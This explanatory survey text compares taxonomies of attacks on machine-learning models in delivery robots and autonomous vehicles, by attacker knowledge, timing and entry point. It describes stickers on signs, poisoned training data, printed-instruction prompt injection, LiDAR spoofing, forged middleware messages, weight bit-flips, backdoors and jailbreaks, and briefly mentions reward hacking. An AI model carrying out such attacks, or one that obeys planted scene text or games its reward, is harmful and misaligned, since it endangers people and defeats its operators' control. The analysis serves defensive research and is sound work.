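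The paper's experiments suggest that these distinctions affect results. Suciu and colleagues designed a poisoning attack for attackers who cannot choose the labels of the examples they add. It worked on four applications spanning three learning algorithms, including with weaker attackers. An earlier black-box evasion attack became less effective when they restricted the attacker in more of these ways. A claim that an attack "works in the black-box setting" may therefore hold only for the kind of ignorance its inventors tested.

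Researchers can also use FAIL to find assumptions that a paper has left out. When Suciu and colleagues checked a well-known evasion attack by Carlini and Wagner, they found that the paper clearly stated what the attacker knew about the model but didn't discuss features. The training data was irrelevant because the attack didn't use it. For defences, Suciu and colleagues ask whether each one hides information or makes the attack harder even for someone who has the information. The difference matters to a robot maker choosing a defence, because the first kind stops working once attackers learn the hidden information.

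### Where the labels disagree

Gong and colleagues, in their survey of robots powered by large general-purpose models, use four levels of access: white-box, grey-box, black-box and "None". Vassilev and colleagues have only the usual three. Applying both sets of definitions to the same attackers gives different answers:

| What the attacker has | Vassilev and colleagues | Gong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
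| Architecture, parameters and training data | White-box | White-box |
| Architecture and parameters, without the training data | Grey-box | White-box |
| Architecture only | Grey-box | No clear place |
| The model's raw scores in reply to queries | Black-box | Grey-box |
| Only the model's final answers to queries | Black-box | Black-box |
| A printed instruction and somewhere to put it | Black-box | None |

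The attacker in the second row can compute exact gradients, so lacking the training data makes no practical difference for evasion. Vassilev and colleagues leave training data out of their description of white-box evasion. The fourth row is more of a problem, because someone who pools results from several papers could count the same score-based attack as grey-box in one and black-box in another, and conclude that the papers describe two different attackers.

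Part of the confusion comes from treating knowledge and access as the same thing. Vassilev and colleagues list sending queries as a capability, separate from knowledge, but they also include it in their description of a black-box attacker. Two attackers can know equally little about the sign classifier while one has 1,000 queries and the other has a single sticker and one chance to use it. The first is much more dangerous, but both are called black-box attackers.

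Gong and colleagues count access to the training pipeline as white-box access. Of the eight attacks they list that tamper with the model itself, seven are white-box. Of the eight that mislead it with words, such as jailbreaks (requests worded to get past a model's safety training) and small edits to the task instruction, seven are black-box. This contrast partly reflects a real difference, since talking to a robot is easier than getting into its training pipeline. But the counts don't show how many attacks require knowledge of the model's parameters, because someone who slips a few bad demonstrations into a dataset has white-box access under this definition and may never see a single parameter.

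The printed instruction to leave all parcels beneath it is the hardest case to classify. The person who puts it up needs to know that the robot can read and might obey, but doesn't need to query the robot or know its architecture, weights or training data. Gong and colleagues classify two attacks of this type as "None". In one, researchers put misleading signs in the scene. In the other, they also chose the position and angle of the text so that it stayed legible to a moving camera, which requires some knowledge of where the camera will be.

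"None" describes this attacker better than "black-box", which suggests someone probing a system from outside. However, Gong and colleagues define "none" as covering cases where access is not a necessary assumption, and their examples are risks without an attacker and general privacy exposures. They also apply it to reward hacking, where a robot learns to score well on an imperfect measure of success without doing the job properly. A deliberate attack and an accident of training therefore get the same label, even though a guard watching for people putting up signs could prevent only the attack.

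It also helps to separate what an attack requires from what the attacker knows. The robot's chief engineer, who has white-box knowledge, could put up the same printed instruction as a passer-by, but the attack requires none of that knowledge. A defence that relied on keeping the weights secret would fail against both.

### Knowing the model and knowing the machine

All of these schemes can describe what an attacker knows about a model. A vehicle or robot also has other software, several sensors and a set of rules for turning the model's output into movement. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2025) labels knowledge of the model separately from knowledge of the rest of the system. It covers 21 papers in which attacks on a vehicle's neural networks made the whole vehicle fail, for example by colliding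 or leaving the road.

At the model level, they define white-box as full access to the code that created the model and to its data, and black-box as knowing only the inputs the model accepts and the outputs it produces. They define no grey-box level for models. At the system level, a white-box attacker has unrestricted access to the whole system, including source code, hardware specifications and the models. A grey-box attacker has some of this access, for example to the code of some components. A black-box attacker knows only what goes into the vehicle's sensors and what its actuators do.

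The most common attacker in the 21 papers had white-box knowledge of the model and black-box knowledge of the system. Only four papers included a black-box attack on the model. In three of those, the attacker painted marks on the road or projected images onto a surface, which requires no gradients.

Suppose the delivery robot's maker took its sign classifier from a public website. An attacker downloads the same network, designs a sticker that makes it classify a 30 km/h limit as 50 km/h, and puts the sticker on a sign along the robot's route. The sticker works, but the robot behaves no differently because its top speed is 3 metres per second, or about 11 km/h. The attacker had complete knowledge of the model but didn't know how the rest of the robot would use its output.

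A former maintenance technician might be in the opposite position. The technician has never seen the classifier's weights, but knows which ROS 2 topic carries the steering commands and what format they take. A forged "turn right" message on that topic would do more harm than the sticker. If "the system" means everything around the model, the technician is white-box on the system and black-box on the model. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues include access to the models in their definition of system-level white-box, so they would have to call the technician grey-box on the system. This is a drawback of their definition, because the attack doesn't require knowing the weights.

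White-box knowledge of a robot's model may be easier to get than it sounds, because similar surrogate models are often available. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues consider such knowledge unrealistic in practice unless the model leaks or the attacker has a very similar surrogate. Gong and colleagues list eight VLA systems and class five as public, meaning that outsiders can reuse their code, weights, data or benchmarks. If a robot maker fine-tunes a model with published weights, an attacker can download the original and compute attacks on it. Whether those attacks transfer to the robot's model depends on how much the fine-tuning changed it.

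The same survey of vehicle attacks concludes that hiding a vehicle's design should not be assumed to make it safer, since nearly every attack succeeded without knowledge of the system. This evidence is weaker than it looks because most of the experiments took place in simulators, where the researchers could watch and log much more than an outsider could on a road, and use that information to adjust their attacks. One of the 21 papers also found that accounting for the vehicle's physical properties, such as its braking and steering limits, raised success rates by about 70%.

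Readers also can't infer much about an attacker's access from the label "black-box" at the system level. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues describe some attackers as white-box on the model and black-box on the system, including some who install malware in the vehicle to replace its camera images. These attackers may not have read the vehicle's source code, but their code runs on its computers, and stopping them takes very different defences from stopping an attack that uses a sticker.

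The labels were difficult to apply, even for assessors who had read every paper closely. At least two assessors classified each paper, and at first they disagreed most about the attacker's knowledge. Many papers never stated it, so the assessors had to infer it from the description of the algorithm. They settled their differences in weekly meetings, which produced clearer definitions. Readers without those meetings could easily classify the same attack differently.

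## What the standard threat models include and leave out

Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025) say in *FRAME* that evaluations of attacks on machine learning overlook where a system runs, what it depends on and whether an attack is feasible.

A complaint like this can mean that researchers ignore the physical channel (attacks carried by objects, light or sound), components outside the model (such as middleware and firmware), or what the machine does after the model gives a wrong output. Each claim needs its own evidence, and the answers differ between the published taxonomies and the test researchers most often use to measure robustness.

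### The norm-bounded perturbation model

In the earlier attack on the sign classifier, one constraint limited the total change to the image. The norm-bounded perturbation model makes this limit the main rule. The attacker receives an image $x$ with the correct label $y$, and looks for the change $\delta$ that does the most harm within a budget $\varepsilon$:

$$\delta_{\mathrm{adv}} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} L(x + \delta, y).$$

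$L$ is the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's answer is. The norm, written $\|\delta\|_p$, measures the size of the change. With $p = \infty$ it is the largest change to any one pixel, with $p = 2$ it is the straight-line distance between the two images, and with $p = 0$ it is the number of pixels that differ. Researchers then report how often the model $f$ is wrong on the altered images:

$$\Pr_{(x,y)}\left[f(x + \delta_{\mathrm{adv}}) \neq y\right].$$

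Suppose pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, $p = \infty$ and $\varepsilon = 0.03$. The attacker can brighten or darken every pixel by up to 3% of the full range, which a person would probably not notice. A black sticker on white lettering changes some pixels by 1, which is more than 30 times the limit. Shifting the picture sideways by one pixel can also exceed the limit. If a row of pixels changes from $(0, 0, 1, 1)$ to $(0, 0, 0, 1)$, the third pixel has changed by 1, although the sign looks the same.

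The model grew out of a surprising 2013 finding by Szegedy and colleagues that tiny changes to an image could make an accurate neural network misclassify it. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) explains that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy later proposed the norm-bounded version as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, hoping that solutions would carry over to harder problems. Evaluation is easy because a small enough change shouldn't alter what a picture shows, so researchers can reuse the original label without having anyone check the new image.

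The approach spread quickly. Gilmer and colleagues found the same rules in well over fifty papers on defences, and *Evasion Attacks* (2026) still defines adversarial examples as inputs that stay close to the original under a chosen constraint.

Gilmer and colleagues object to presenting this toy problem as a security problem. They looked for a real product whose attackers would need to make invisible changes, but found no convincing example. People who illegally stream a boxing match, for instance, get past copyright filters by cropping the picture or filming a television screen, and their viewers notice but don't mind. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which needs no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle.

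They propose asking instead what the attacker must preserve. The strictest of their five options allows only undetectable changes to a given input. Three others require the attacker to keep the content of a given input, to produce something that looks unsuspicious, or to include a certain payload, such as working malware. The last sets no requirement. The sticker on the delivery robot's route might only need to look unsuspicious, and at night it might not even need to do that.

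An experiment with handwritten digits shows how much a defence's success depends on which changes the attacker is allowed to make. The best defence at the time had survived many attacks that changed pixels by up to 0.3. Gilmer and colleagues left each digit readable but changed the background pixels by any amount, and the defence failed completely. They also drew a line across each image at a random angle, which caused an error after a median of six queries and required no knowledge of the model.

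The original claim for the defence did not cover such changes, so it still held. But it would be wrong to take it as a claim that the classifier was secure in general.

Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker alters nothing and waits for the model to make an ordinary mistake. Many of the defences they reviewed made the model less accurate on unaltered images, which helps this attacker. A delivery robot with such a defence might resist invisible changes to signs but misread unaltered signs more often.

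### The physical channel

The norm-bounded model does not cover a knocked-over sign, but taxonomies have included physical attacks for about a decade. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) describes the attack surface as a pipeline in which sensors collect information from the physical world, software turns it into digital features, the model produces an output, and another system or a person acts on it. In one example, a car photographs a stop sign, classifies it and stops. An attacker can interfere with the collection or processing of data, corrupt the model or tamper with its output.

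Papernot and colleagues set out to cover the whole pipeline instead of the learning algorithm alone, but there was little research on its physical part. Their table of attacks on deployed models contains 17 works, and only three involve an attacker who has to go through the pipeline to reach the model. One concerns malware, one used photographs of printed altered images, and one used patterns printed on glasses frames to fool face recognition. Papernot and colleagues concluded that changes meant to survive a camera have to be adapted to it and are often larger, so they are poorly suited to a test that favors small changes.

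The NIST taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, also includes the physical channel, with a paragraph on "physically realizable" attacks. Its examples are the glasses frames, black and white stickers on road signs, and ShapeShifter, a method that fools object detectors. Fooling a detector is harder than fooling a classifier because a detector examines many overlapping regions of the image at different scales. The taxonomy also includes LiDAR, as a type of image data.

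Their section on evasion in the real world covers face recognition, phishing pages and malware, but not robots or vehicles. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks for US state agencies. People wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures and videos of someone else. Prosecutors later said a man had used wigs to get fake driving licences past the same service's checks, as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. Masks and wigs are physical attacks on a camera, and they change its image by more than a small perturbation.

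The two taxonomies therefore include the physical channel, although the norm-bounded test leaves it out. The taxonomies' coverage is still limited, because their physical examples are mostly things put in front of a camera. An engineer worried about false LiDAR returns would find a category for the attack but little explanation of how it works.

### Components outside the model

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of AI system (predictive or generative), the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For predictive AI, which covers classifiers such as the robot's sign reader, they list six capabilities:

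- **Training data control:** inserting or changing training examples.
- **Model control:** changing the model's parameters, for example by planting a trigger or sending malicious updates in federated learning.
- **Testing data control:** changing the inputs to a deployed model.
- **Label limit:** a restriction on the attacker, who cannot choose the labels of the poisoned examples.
- **Source code control:** changing the code of the learning algorithm, including its random number generator and outside libraries.
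- **Query access:** sending inputs to the model and seeing its predictions.

All six concern the model or the data and code that produce it. None describes an attacker who can send messages between a robot's programs or alter the firmware in its motor controller. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems also face attacks on the platforms that run them, but deliberately leave those to "traditional cybersecurity taxonomies".

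The six attacks on the delivery robot show what this choice means in practice:

| Attack | Nearest place in the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues | Place in the pipeline by Papernot and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sticker on a sign | Testing data control | Physical world |
| Poisoned fine-tuning data | Training data control | Collection of training data |
| Printed instruction | Indirect prompt injection, under generative AI | Physical world |
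| False LiDAR return | Testing data control | Sensor |
| Forged middleware message | Outside its scope | Tampering with the output |
| Flipped bit in the weights | Model control, but not the hardware route | Corrupting the model |

All six have a place in the pipeline, but for some of those places no categories have been developed. Papernot and colleagues mention tampering with outputs, but their table of attacks on deployed models has no row for it. They also leave out trusted computing platforms, which use hardware to protect software and data, and they treat access to the computers used for training as an ordinary access-control problem.

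*An Empirical Investigation of Randomized Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) takes its attack surface from Papernot and colleagues but narrows it further. It allows attacks on physical objects, cameras and preprocessing, but excludes attacks on the model's outputs and on the actions that follow from them. That is reasonable for testing a defence of the classifier, but it leaves out the part of the pipeline where someone could forge a steering command.

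The NIST taxonomy leaves out most components other than the model, but it states this limit explicitly, so it is too strong to say that it "ignores" them. Leaving forged messages to network security is also sensible, since that field already deals with them. It is a separate question whether MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and similar resources cover everything else.

The flipped bit is harder to classify because the attacker reaches it through the hardware, but the damage is a changed model parameter. A hardware team might check only that the robot still starts and drives, while the machine-learning team assumes that the weights in memory are the ones it tested. Each team could follow its own taxonomy and still miss the attack. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018), a later paper by Papernot, notes that the security of a model and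 the security of the surrounding system affect each other, and recommends layered defences across the whole system.

### What attackers do to deployed systems

The strongest evidence that the model gets too much attention comes from companies that already face attackers. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that threat models usually describe an attacker's goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy only in relation to the model, which is one component of a larger system.

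"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" includes a case study of Facebook's spam defences, which have several layers that each combine machine learning with other techniques. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few posts reach. Because the decision combines several layers and takes time, a spammer doesn't get the quick, clear answers that most black-box attacks need. A spam classifier tested on its own, with unlimited queries, is therefore much easier to attack than the full system.

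Apruzzese and colleagues also searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, for incidents involving adversarial examples or gradients and found none. They then asked a security company for web pages that had confused its phishing detector. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the detector marked 4,600 samples as uncertain, and the researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among them. (Apruzzese and colleagues give the number of uncertain samples as 9,000 in slides for a 2023 talk.) The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, which people did long before deep learning.

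This sample is limited to pages on which the detector was unsure. An attacker who used gradients well could produce a phishing page that the detector confidently accepted, and the sample would not include it. The case study shows that simple tricks cause trouble for a modern detector, but it can't show that nobody uses sophisticated ones. In their slides, Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)."

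The economic argument is easier to apply to robots. Attackers choose the working method that takes the fewest resources, and researchers usually measure those resources in queries, which leaves out human effort. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. A team with a deadline might reasonably prefer the third-placed team's approach.

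Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 88 papers on adversarial machine learning presented at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, out of 1,549 papers in total. Only three gave a cost in money, and none measured human effort. Most (80%) used benchmarks in their experiments, and 63% concerned computer vision. They also found a growing number of papers in which attackers bypass the model and target other parts of the system.

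More recent work has mostly applied the same argument to particular systems. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats it for software that detects network intrusions, where outsiders normally can't query the detector or see its gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best one instead of computing a gradient. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that attacks work less well on real cloud services than published success rates suggest (over 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries).

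None of these systems is a robot, and the balance of effort and reward for an attacker could be different for one. Standing in front of a delivery robot is easier than attacking its model. But a thief who wants to redirect many parcels without attracting attention may gain more from an attack on the model that works on every robot in the fleet, especially if the maker started from a model with public weights.

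### Effects beyond the model's output

Gilmer and colleagues reject most of the norm-bounded rules but still define an attacker's success as causing a labelling error. They accept that this definition would miss something important when an attacker has an easier way to reach the same goal. The error rate in the formula also counts every wrong label equally.

Suppose two sign classifiers each face 100 altered signs. The first gets 10 wrong, all of them parking signs that the delivery robot doesn't use. The second gets two wrong, but both are stop signs at crossings. Under the norm-bounded test, their error rates are 10% and 2%, so the more dangerous classifier ranks as more robust. A misread stop sign also doesn't always lead to an accident, since the robot may detect the approaching car and brake. Gilmer and colleagues point out that designers of self-driving cars have to plan for missing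 and misread signs anyway.

Papernot and colleagues consider what happens to the machine. In one of their examples, an attacker makes a car misread a sign and accelerate. In another, false visual input makes a car stop immediately, blocking a motorway. They also observe that availability is hard to define for a model in isolation but makes sense for the whole system. A classifier that promptly outputs "stop" every time is available in the narrow sense, but a delivery robot that relies on it can't make deliveries.

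However, Papernot and colleagues give these effects no categories of their own. Their pipeline also ends when the system acts, so it doesn't show how the action changes the next observation, as Liu and colleagues' closed loop does. An attack that turns the robot slightly at each step, until the kerb is out of the camera's view, would appear in the pipeline as a series of small, unrelated errors. Papernot and colleagues place the wider study of AI and safety outside their scope.

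Vassilev and colleagues mention cars swerving into oncoming lanes in their introduction, but they would classify both a swerve and a mislabelled photograph as integrity violations. For generative AI, they add a category for misuse, meaning attempts to get round a model's safeguards. They also include a category for compromising connected resources and a section of less than a page on agents.

Even Shapira and colleagues, who designed FRAME to take deployment into account, describe damage as failures of the model. They ask a system's owner to rate, from 0 to 1, how serious it would be if the model gave wrong outputs, leaked its training data or used too many resources. The owner of a delivery robot could give wrong outputs a high rating because they might cause a collision. But the rating doesn't show how the error would lead to the collision or which part of the robot could prevent it.

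The claim that standard threat models neglect system-level effects is therefore the best supported of the three. The texts give vivid examples of what might happen to a vehicle, but an engineer can't use their categories to distinguish a harmless error from a fatal one.

### The case for a narrow scope

Researchers have good reasons to study the model separately. Engineers have known for decades how to verify which program sent a message, but they have no comparable remedy for a classifier that changes its answer when someone alters a few pixels. Vassilev and colleagues note that the widely used learning algorithms lack the formal security proofs available for some cryptography, so most defences rely on experimental evidence. If a study of adversarial machine learning also covered every weak password and unprotected cable, those familiar problems could easily distract from the new one.

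Knocking over a stop sign is easier than designing a sticker that makes a neural network classify it as a speed limit sign, but the missing sign would mislead a human driver too. The sticker, which a person would ignore, reveals something specific about how the network processes images. Gilmer and colleagues stress that people and hand-written programs can also be fooled, but they give the strange and poorly understood failures of learned systems as a reason to study them.

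A narrow test also makes results comparable. Two laboratories that use the same images, norm and budget can rank their defences directly. If one tests a sticker at noon from 5 metres and the other at dusk from 20, neither can tell whether a better result comes from the defence or from the test conditions. Precise rules also make claims easier to refute. Gilmer and colleagues treat the long history of broken defences as a warning, because finding the worst possible change exactly is computationally intractable in general and researchers keep overestimating robustness. That history also shows the value of precise rules, since nobody could have refuted a vague claim that a model was "secure in practice".

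Goodfellow, who helped to invent the norm-bounded test, also co-wrote the paper criticising it. In a footnote he defends research on small perturbations as basic research that may later matter for security. The test can also be useful as a minimum requirement. A sign classifier that fails after an invisible change has a real fault, even if no vandal would exploit it. Passing the test is much less informative. Researchers originally hoped that solutions to the toy problem would generalise, but Gilmer and colleagues report that the best defences were mostly optimised for the test itself and did not seem to work under other threat models.

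Goodfellow also wants researchers to weigh robustness against ordinary accuracy by estimating the conditions in which a model will run. In one comparison he and his co-authors reproduce, a defended model, ALP, made more mistakes than an undefended one on normal images and fewer on attacked ones. ALP was the better choice only if at least 7.1% of inputs were attacked. To illustrate, 7.1% of the delivery robot's 12,000-frame trip is 852 frames. An attacker who corrupts only the 70 frames of the road crossing stays far below that threshold, so comparing average error would favour the undefended model. The robot's maker would have to give those 70 frames much more weight than the rest, and would need to know about the road and the brakes to decide how much.

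## Adding location to the classification

An engineer deciding which part of a robot to protect needs to know where in the robot attacks occur, as well as when they happen and what the attacker knows. Several recent surveys therefore classify attacks by location, but they mean different things by "location".

### Three meanings of "where"

The printed instruction to leave all parcels beneath it enters the robot through the street scene, which a properly working camera records. It targets the planner, and the harm occurs on the pavement, where the parcels are left for whoever put up the sign. Three researchers could correctly classify it in three ways, as an attack on the scene, on the planner or on deliveries, and anyone counting their papers might think they had studied three different attacks.

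*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) sorts more than 400 papers by capability: perception, cognition, planning, action and interaction, and "agentic" functions such as memory and the use of software tools. Perception is the largest group, with 191 papers, although some of these are about removing haze from photographs and involve no attacker. This grouping helps someone who works on cameras find relevant research, but it gives little indication of how an attacker would reach the camera.

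Vulnerabilities can also be classified by origin. *Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2025) separates exogenous vulnerabilities, which come from outside the robot, from endogenous ones, such as worn parts and software bugs. It adds an "inter-dimensional" class for combinations of the two, such as a network attack that uses a software flaw to take control of a robot. Most successful attacks fit this third class, because an outsider usually needs an internal weakness to exploit. A sticker on a sign, for example, exploits a weakness in the sign classifier, but the paper lists such attacks as exogenous.

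Two surveys from 2026 instead sort attacks by where they get in.

### The first compromised trust boundary

Liu and colleagues, whose survey runs to August 2026, describe an attack with four items:

$$\mathcal{A} = \langle B_0, M, P, E \rangle.$$

$B_0$ is the entry point, the first trust boundary where the attacker makes the system's information untrustworthy. $M$ is the mechanism, or technical method. $P = (B_1, \ldots, B_k)$ is the propagation path, the list of boundaries the compromise crosses afterwards, and $E$ is the final effect. For the printed instruction, $B_0$ is the street scene and $M$ is prompt injection, the planting of instructions in material a model reads. $P$ runs through the planner to the robot's commands, and $E$ is a pile of misdelivered parcels.

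Recording $M$ separately from $B_0$ fixes a weakness of older labels. "Prompt injection" describes a method, but the planted text could come from a customer's request, writing on a wall, a retrieved document or another robot. A robot maker would defend against each of these differently. The labels "patch", "backdoor" and "jailbreak" have the same problem, so Liu and colleagues don't use any of the four as the name of a location.

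They list twelve possible entry points, which they call attack surfaces, in five layers. The examples here apply them to the upgraded delivery robot:

| Layer | Attack surface | What the attacker might corrupt first |
|---|---|---|
| Development and supply chain | Model, data and supply chain | Fine-tuning photographs, or a model file that the maker downloads |
| External information | User instructions | The delivery request itself |
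| | Context and memory | A stored note that parcels for number 12 go in the bin store |
| | Physical semantic environment (meaningful content in the scene) | A wall, by adding an instruction that the robot reads correctly |
| | Perception and sensors | A camera image or a LiDAR scan |
| | World state and localisation | The robot's map or its estimated position |
| Cognition and decision | Internal reasoning | The planner's written reasoning or internal activations |
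| | Task planning | The order of stops |
| | Action interface | The structured command that tells the robot to unlock its compartment |
| Infrastructure and collaboration | Middleware, network and external services | A message on a ROS 2 topic |
| | Communication between robots | Another robot's claim that a street is closed |
| Physical execution | Execution control and availability | Motor commands or the emergency stop |

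An attack's later effects do not change its entry point. If a malicious customer request leads to a dangerous motor command, the entry point is still the user's instructions. An attack enters at execution control only if the attacker acts directly on the motors, the stopping mechanism or the resources the robot needs to keep running. Without this rule, most successful attacks would go in the last row, because most end with the robot moving wrongly or not moving at all.

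For cases that seem to fit several rows, Liu and colleagues provide twelve yes-or-no questions, one for each surface, to ask in a fixed order. The first "yes" gives the entry point.

The order of the questions doesn't always match the order of events. For example, the attacker who stages misleading scenes so that the robot's own snapshots corrupt its next version enters through the street scene and reaches the training data later. The attack is still assigned to the supply chain, because the first question is whether malicious influence got into training. This is sensible, since the lasting damage is in the next model, but it results from the rule that the training question takes priority.

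The forged "turn right" message is harder to classify. The question about changes to action commands comes before the one about middleware, so someone following the list literally could stop at the action interface. The definitions suggest middleware, because the weakness is that the robot doesn't check who sent the message. Liu and colleagues' discussion of middleware also covers attackers who alter messages in transit. Two careful people could therefore classify the forged message differently, depending on whether they relied on the questions or the definitions.

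### Scene text, stickers and triggers

Liu and colleagues assign the printed instruction and the sticker to different entry points. An attack enters through the physical semantic environment if the robot correctly reads real text in the scene, and through perception if the attacker corrupts the pixels, light, sound or other raw signal.

Better perception would not stop the robot from obeying a printed instruction. Screening for malicious text may not help either, since "turn left" is a harmless sentence. The robot needs to track where each piece of information came from and what that source is allowed to change. For example, it could let the customer choose the destination but treat text on a wall only as information about the surroundings.

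Stickers fit the definition less well. Liu and colleagues count them as perception attacks, which they define by a corrupted observation, but the camera records the sticker accurately. The error comes when the network interprets the picture. A clearer test would be whether the robot understands the content as a person would. A home-made "road closed" sign would then belong with the printed instruction, and a sticker that makes the robot read a stop sign as a speed limit would belong under perception.

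Even then, some attacks would fall between the two. An attacker could test many wordings, typefaces and colours on a copy of the model and print the most effective combination. The text would still be legible, but the attack's success would depend partly on quirks of the network. The robot would need both a rule about who may give orders and a more robust way of reading text.

For backdoors, the entry point is where the attacker planted the behaviour. The attack belongs under model, data and supply chain even if a camera later picks up the trigger, and coders record separately how the trigger arrives. If the trigger is a red postbox, for example, nobody has tampered with the street and the camera is working correctly, so an engineer who inspected the camera would find no fault.

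Recording both the entry point and the trigger also helps with the timing problem, since a backdoor can involve one action before deployment and another afterwards. The entry point identifies the first action, and the trigger record identifies the second. Liu and colleagues warn that good performance on ordinary tasks is no evidence that a model is free of backdoors, because attackers design backdoors to preserve that performance. They recommend tracing where training data came from, checking that nobody has altered the model's weights, searching for triggers, and testing whether a backdoor survives further fine-tuning.

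### Four layers around the model

Gong and colleagues, who last updated their list of papers in June 2026, use a coarser scheme of four nested layers:

- **Foundation model:** the large general-purpose model itself, including its parameters, training updates and internal representations.
- **Embodied system:** the workings of a single robot, from sensing and planning to execution.
- **Supporting ecosystem:** the cloud services, communication links, memory modules, outside tools and suppliers that the robot depends on.
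- **Governance impact:** regulation, accountability and wider effects on people and society.

The classification assigns each study to the layer where the risk is mainly introduced, even if the consequences appear elsewhere. For example, a backdoored model and a malicious software package could both cause a robot to hit someone, but they belong in different layers. BadVLA plants a backdoor in a VLA's parameters, so it belongs in the foundation model layer. A malicious package for ROS 2's security tools belongs in the supporting ecosystem.

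To describe an attack's location, they record both the layer and which of seven components it affects: perception, planning, policy (which chooses the actions), motion control, execution, middleware or external infrastructure. In their scheme, an attack can therefore be introduced in the ecosystem and target the robot's middleware.

The governance layer does not fit the rule about where a risk begins, because it describes consequences. Gong and colleagues say that its security risks arise when failures in the other three layers turn into harm, such as an injury or a dispute over liability. Only those three layers can therefore be used to locate an attack. The governance layer is still a useful reminder that, after a collision, investigators may need update histories and logs to work out which supplier was responsible.

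### Coding the six attacks

This table gives the timing, knowledge and location of the six attacks on the delivery robot. The knowledge column shows the minimum an attacker would need to know about the model, since a well-informed attacker could carry out any of the attacks.

| Attack | Timing | Knowledge of the model | Entry point, using the surfaces of Liu and colleagues | Layer, using the scheme of Gong and colleagues |
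|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker on a sign | Deployment | Black-box | Perception and sensors | Embodied system, or foundation model if the planner reads the sign itself |
| Poisoned fine-tuning data | Training of the next version | Black-box | Model, data and supply chain | Foundation model |
| Printed instruction | Deployment | Black-box | Physical semantic environment | Foundation model |
| False LiDAR return | Deployment | Black-box | Perception and sensors | Embodied system |
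| Forged middleware message | Deployment | Black-box | Middleware, network and external services | Embodied system |
| Flipped bit in the weights | Deployment | White-box, to choose a useful bit | No clear place | Foundation model |

Four of the six attacks fall into the same category when classified only by timing and knowledge. The sticker, the printed instruction, the false LiDAR return and the forged message are all black-box attacks on a deployed robot. A security team that planned its work from those two columns would treat them as one item when it needs to plan for several.

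Adding the entry point to the classification separates most of these attacks. To defend against the printed instruction, the team needs rules about which sources may give orders. To defend against the forged message, it needs to authenticate the programs that publish on each topic, so that the motors obey only the real navigation software. Neither defence would stop a sticker, which requires a sign classifier that is harder to fool or a second source of information, such as a map of expected signs.

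Recording what the attacker knows about the whole machine would also distinguish the forged message, since its sender has to know the topic and the message format. It would not distinguish the printed instruction from the sticker, because a passer-by with no inside knowledge could put up either.

The sticker and the false LiDAR return still share an entry point, although they need different defences. Training the sign classifier on altered pictures won't remove a false obstacle from the map, but comparing the LiDAR scan with the camera image might. The other items in the tuple distinguish the two attacks, which have different mechanisms, but an engineer who read only the name of the surface would miss the difference.

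The flipped bit fits none of Liu and colleagues' surfaces, so their taxonomy fails the test that every relevant attack has a place, at least for attacks on the computer's hardware. Their supply-chain surface is restricted to attacks that first occur before deployment, but a bit can be flipped while the robot is driving. Their internal-reasoning surface covers what the network computes, but not the stored numbers it uses to do so. Their infrastructure surface lists messages, drivers, networks and cloud services, but not memory chips.

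Gong and colleagues' foundation model layer includes the model's parameters, so it covers hardware attacks that alter them. The same layer also covers the printed instruction and the poisoned photographs, so a team assigned to it would have to check walls, training data and memory chips. The survey's mechanism labels help by separating model compromise from visual manipulation, but they do not distinguish damage caused through hardware from damage caused through training.

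The maker of a robot can't always defend the entry point. It doesn't own the walls along the robot's route and can't stop people from putting up signs. The propagation path shows the next place to defend. For a printed instruction, this is the step where text in the camera image reaches the planner. The maker can label the text as coming from the scene before passing it on, so that the planner can treat it as information without obeying it.

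Defending only at the end of the path is riskier. Gong and colleagues point out that a monitor that blocks unsafe movements cannot remove a poisoned model or repair an outside service that keeps sending bad commands. It would also allow the robot to gently place a parcel under the wrong sign, because the movement itself is safe.

### How two surveys code the same studies

The two surveys cover many of the same attacks, and both claim to classify them by where they begin, so comparing the surveys partly tests how reliable that classification is.

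| Study | Surfaces listed by Liu and colleagues | Layer chosen by Gong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| CHAI: misleading signs in the scene | Physical semantic environment, perception, planning | Foundation model |
| TRAP: a printed patch that corrupts a VLA's written reasoning | Perception, internal reasoning, action interface | Foundation model |
| *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*: direct changes to a VLA's written reasoning | Internal reasoning, planning, action interface | Embodied system |
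| In-context backdoor: poisoned examples in the planner's prompt | Context and memory, supply chain | Foundation model |
| BadVLA: a backdoor in a VLA's parameters | Supply chain, perception, action interface | Foundation model |
| TrojanRobot: a backdoored vision-language component | Supply chain, perception | Supporting ecosystem |
| *On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2*: flaws in access control for messages | Middleware | Embodied system |

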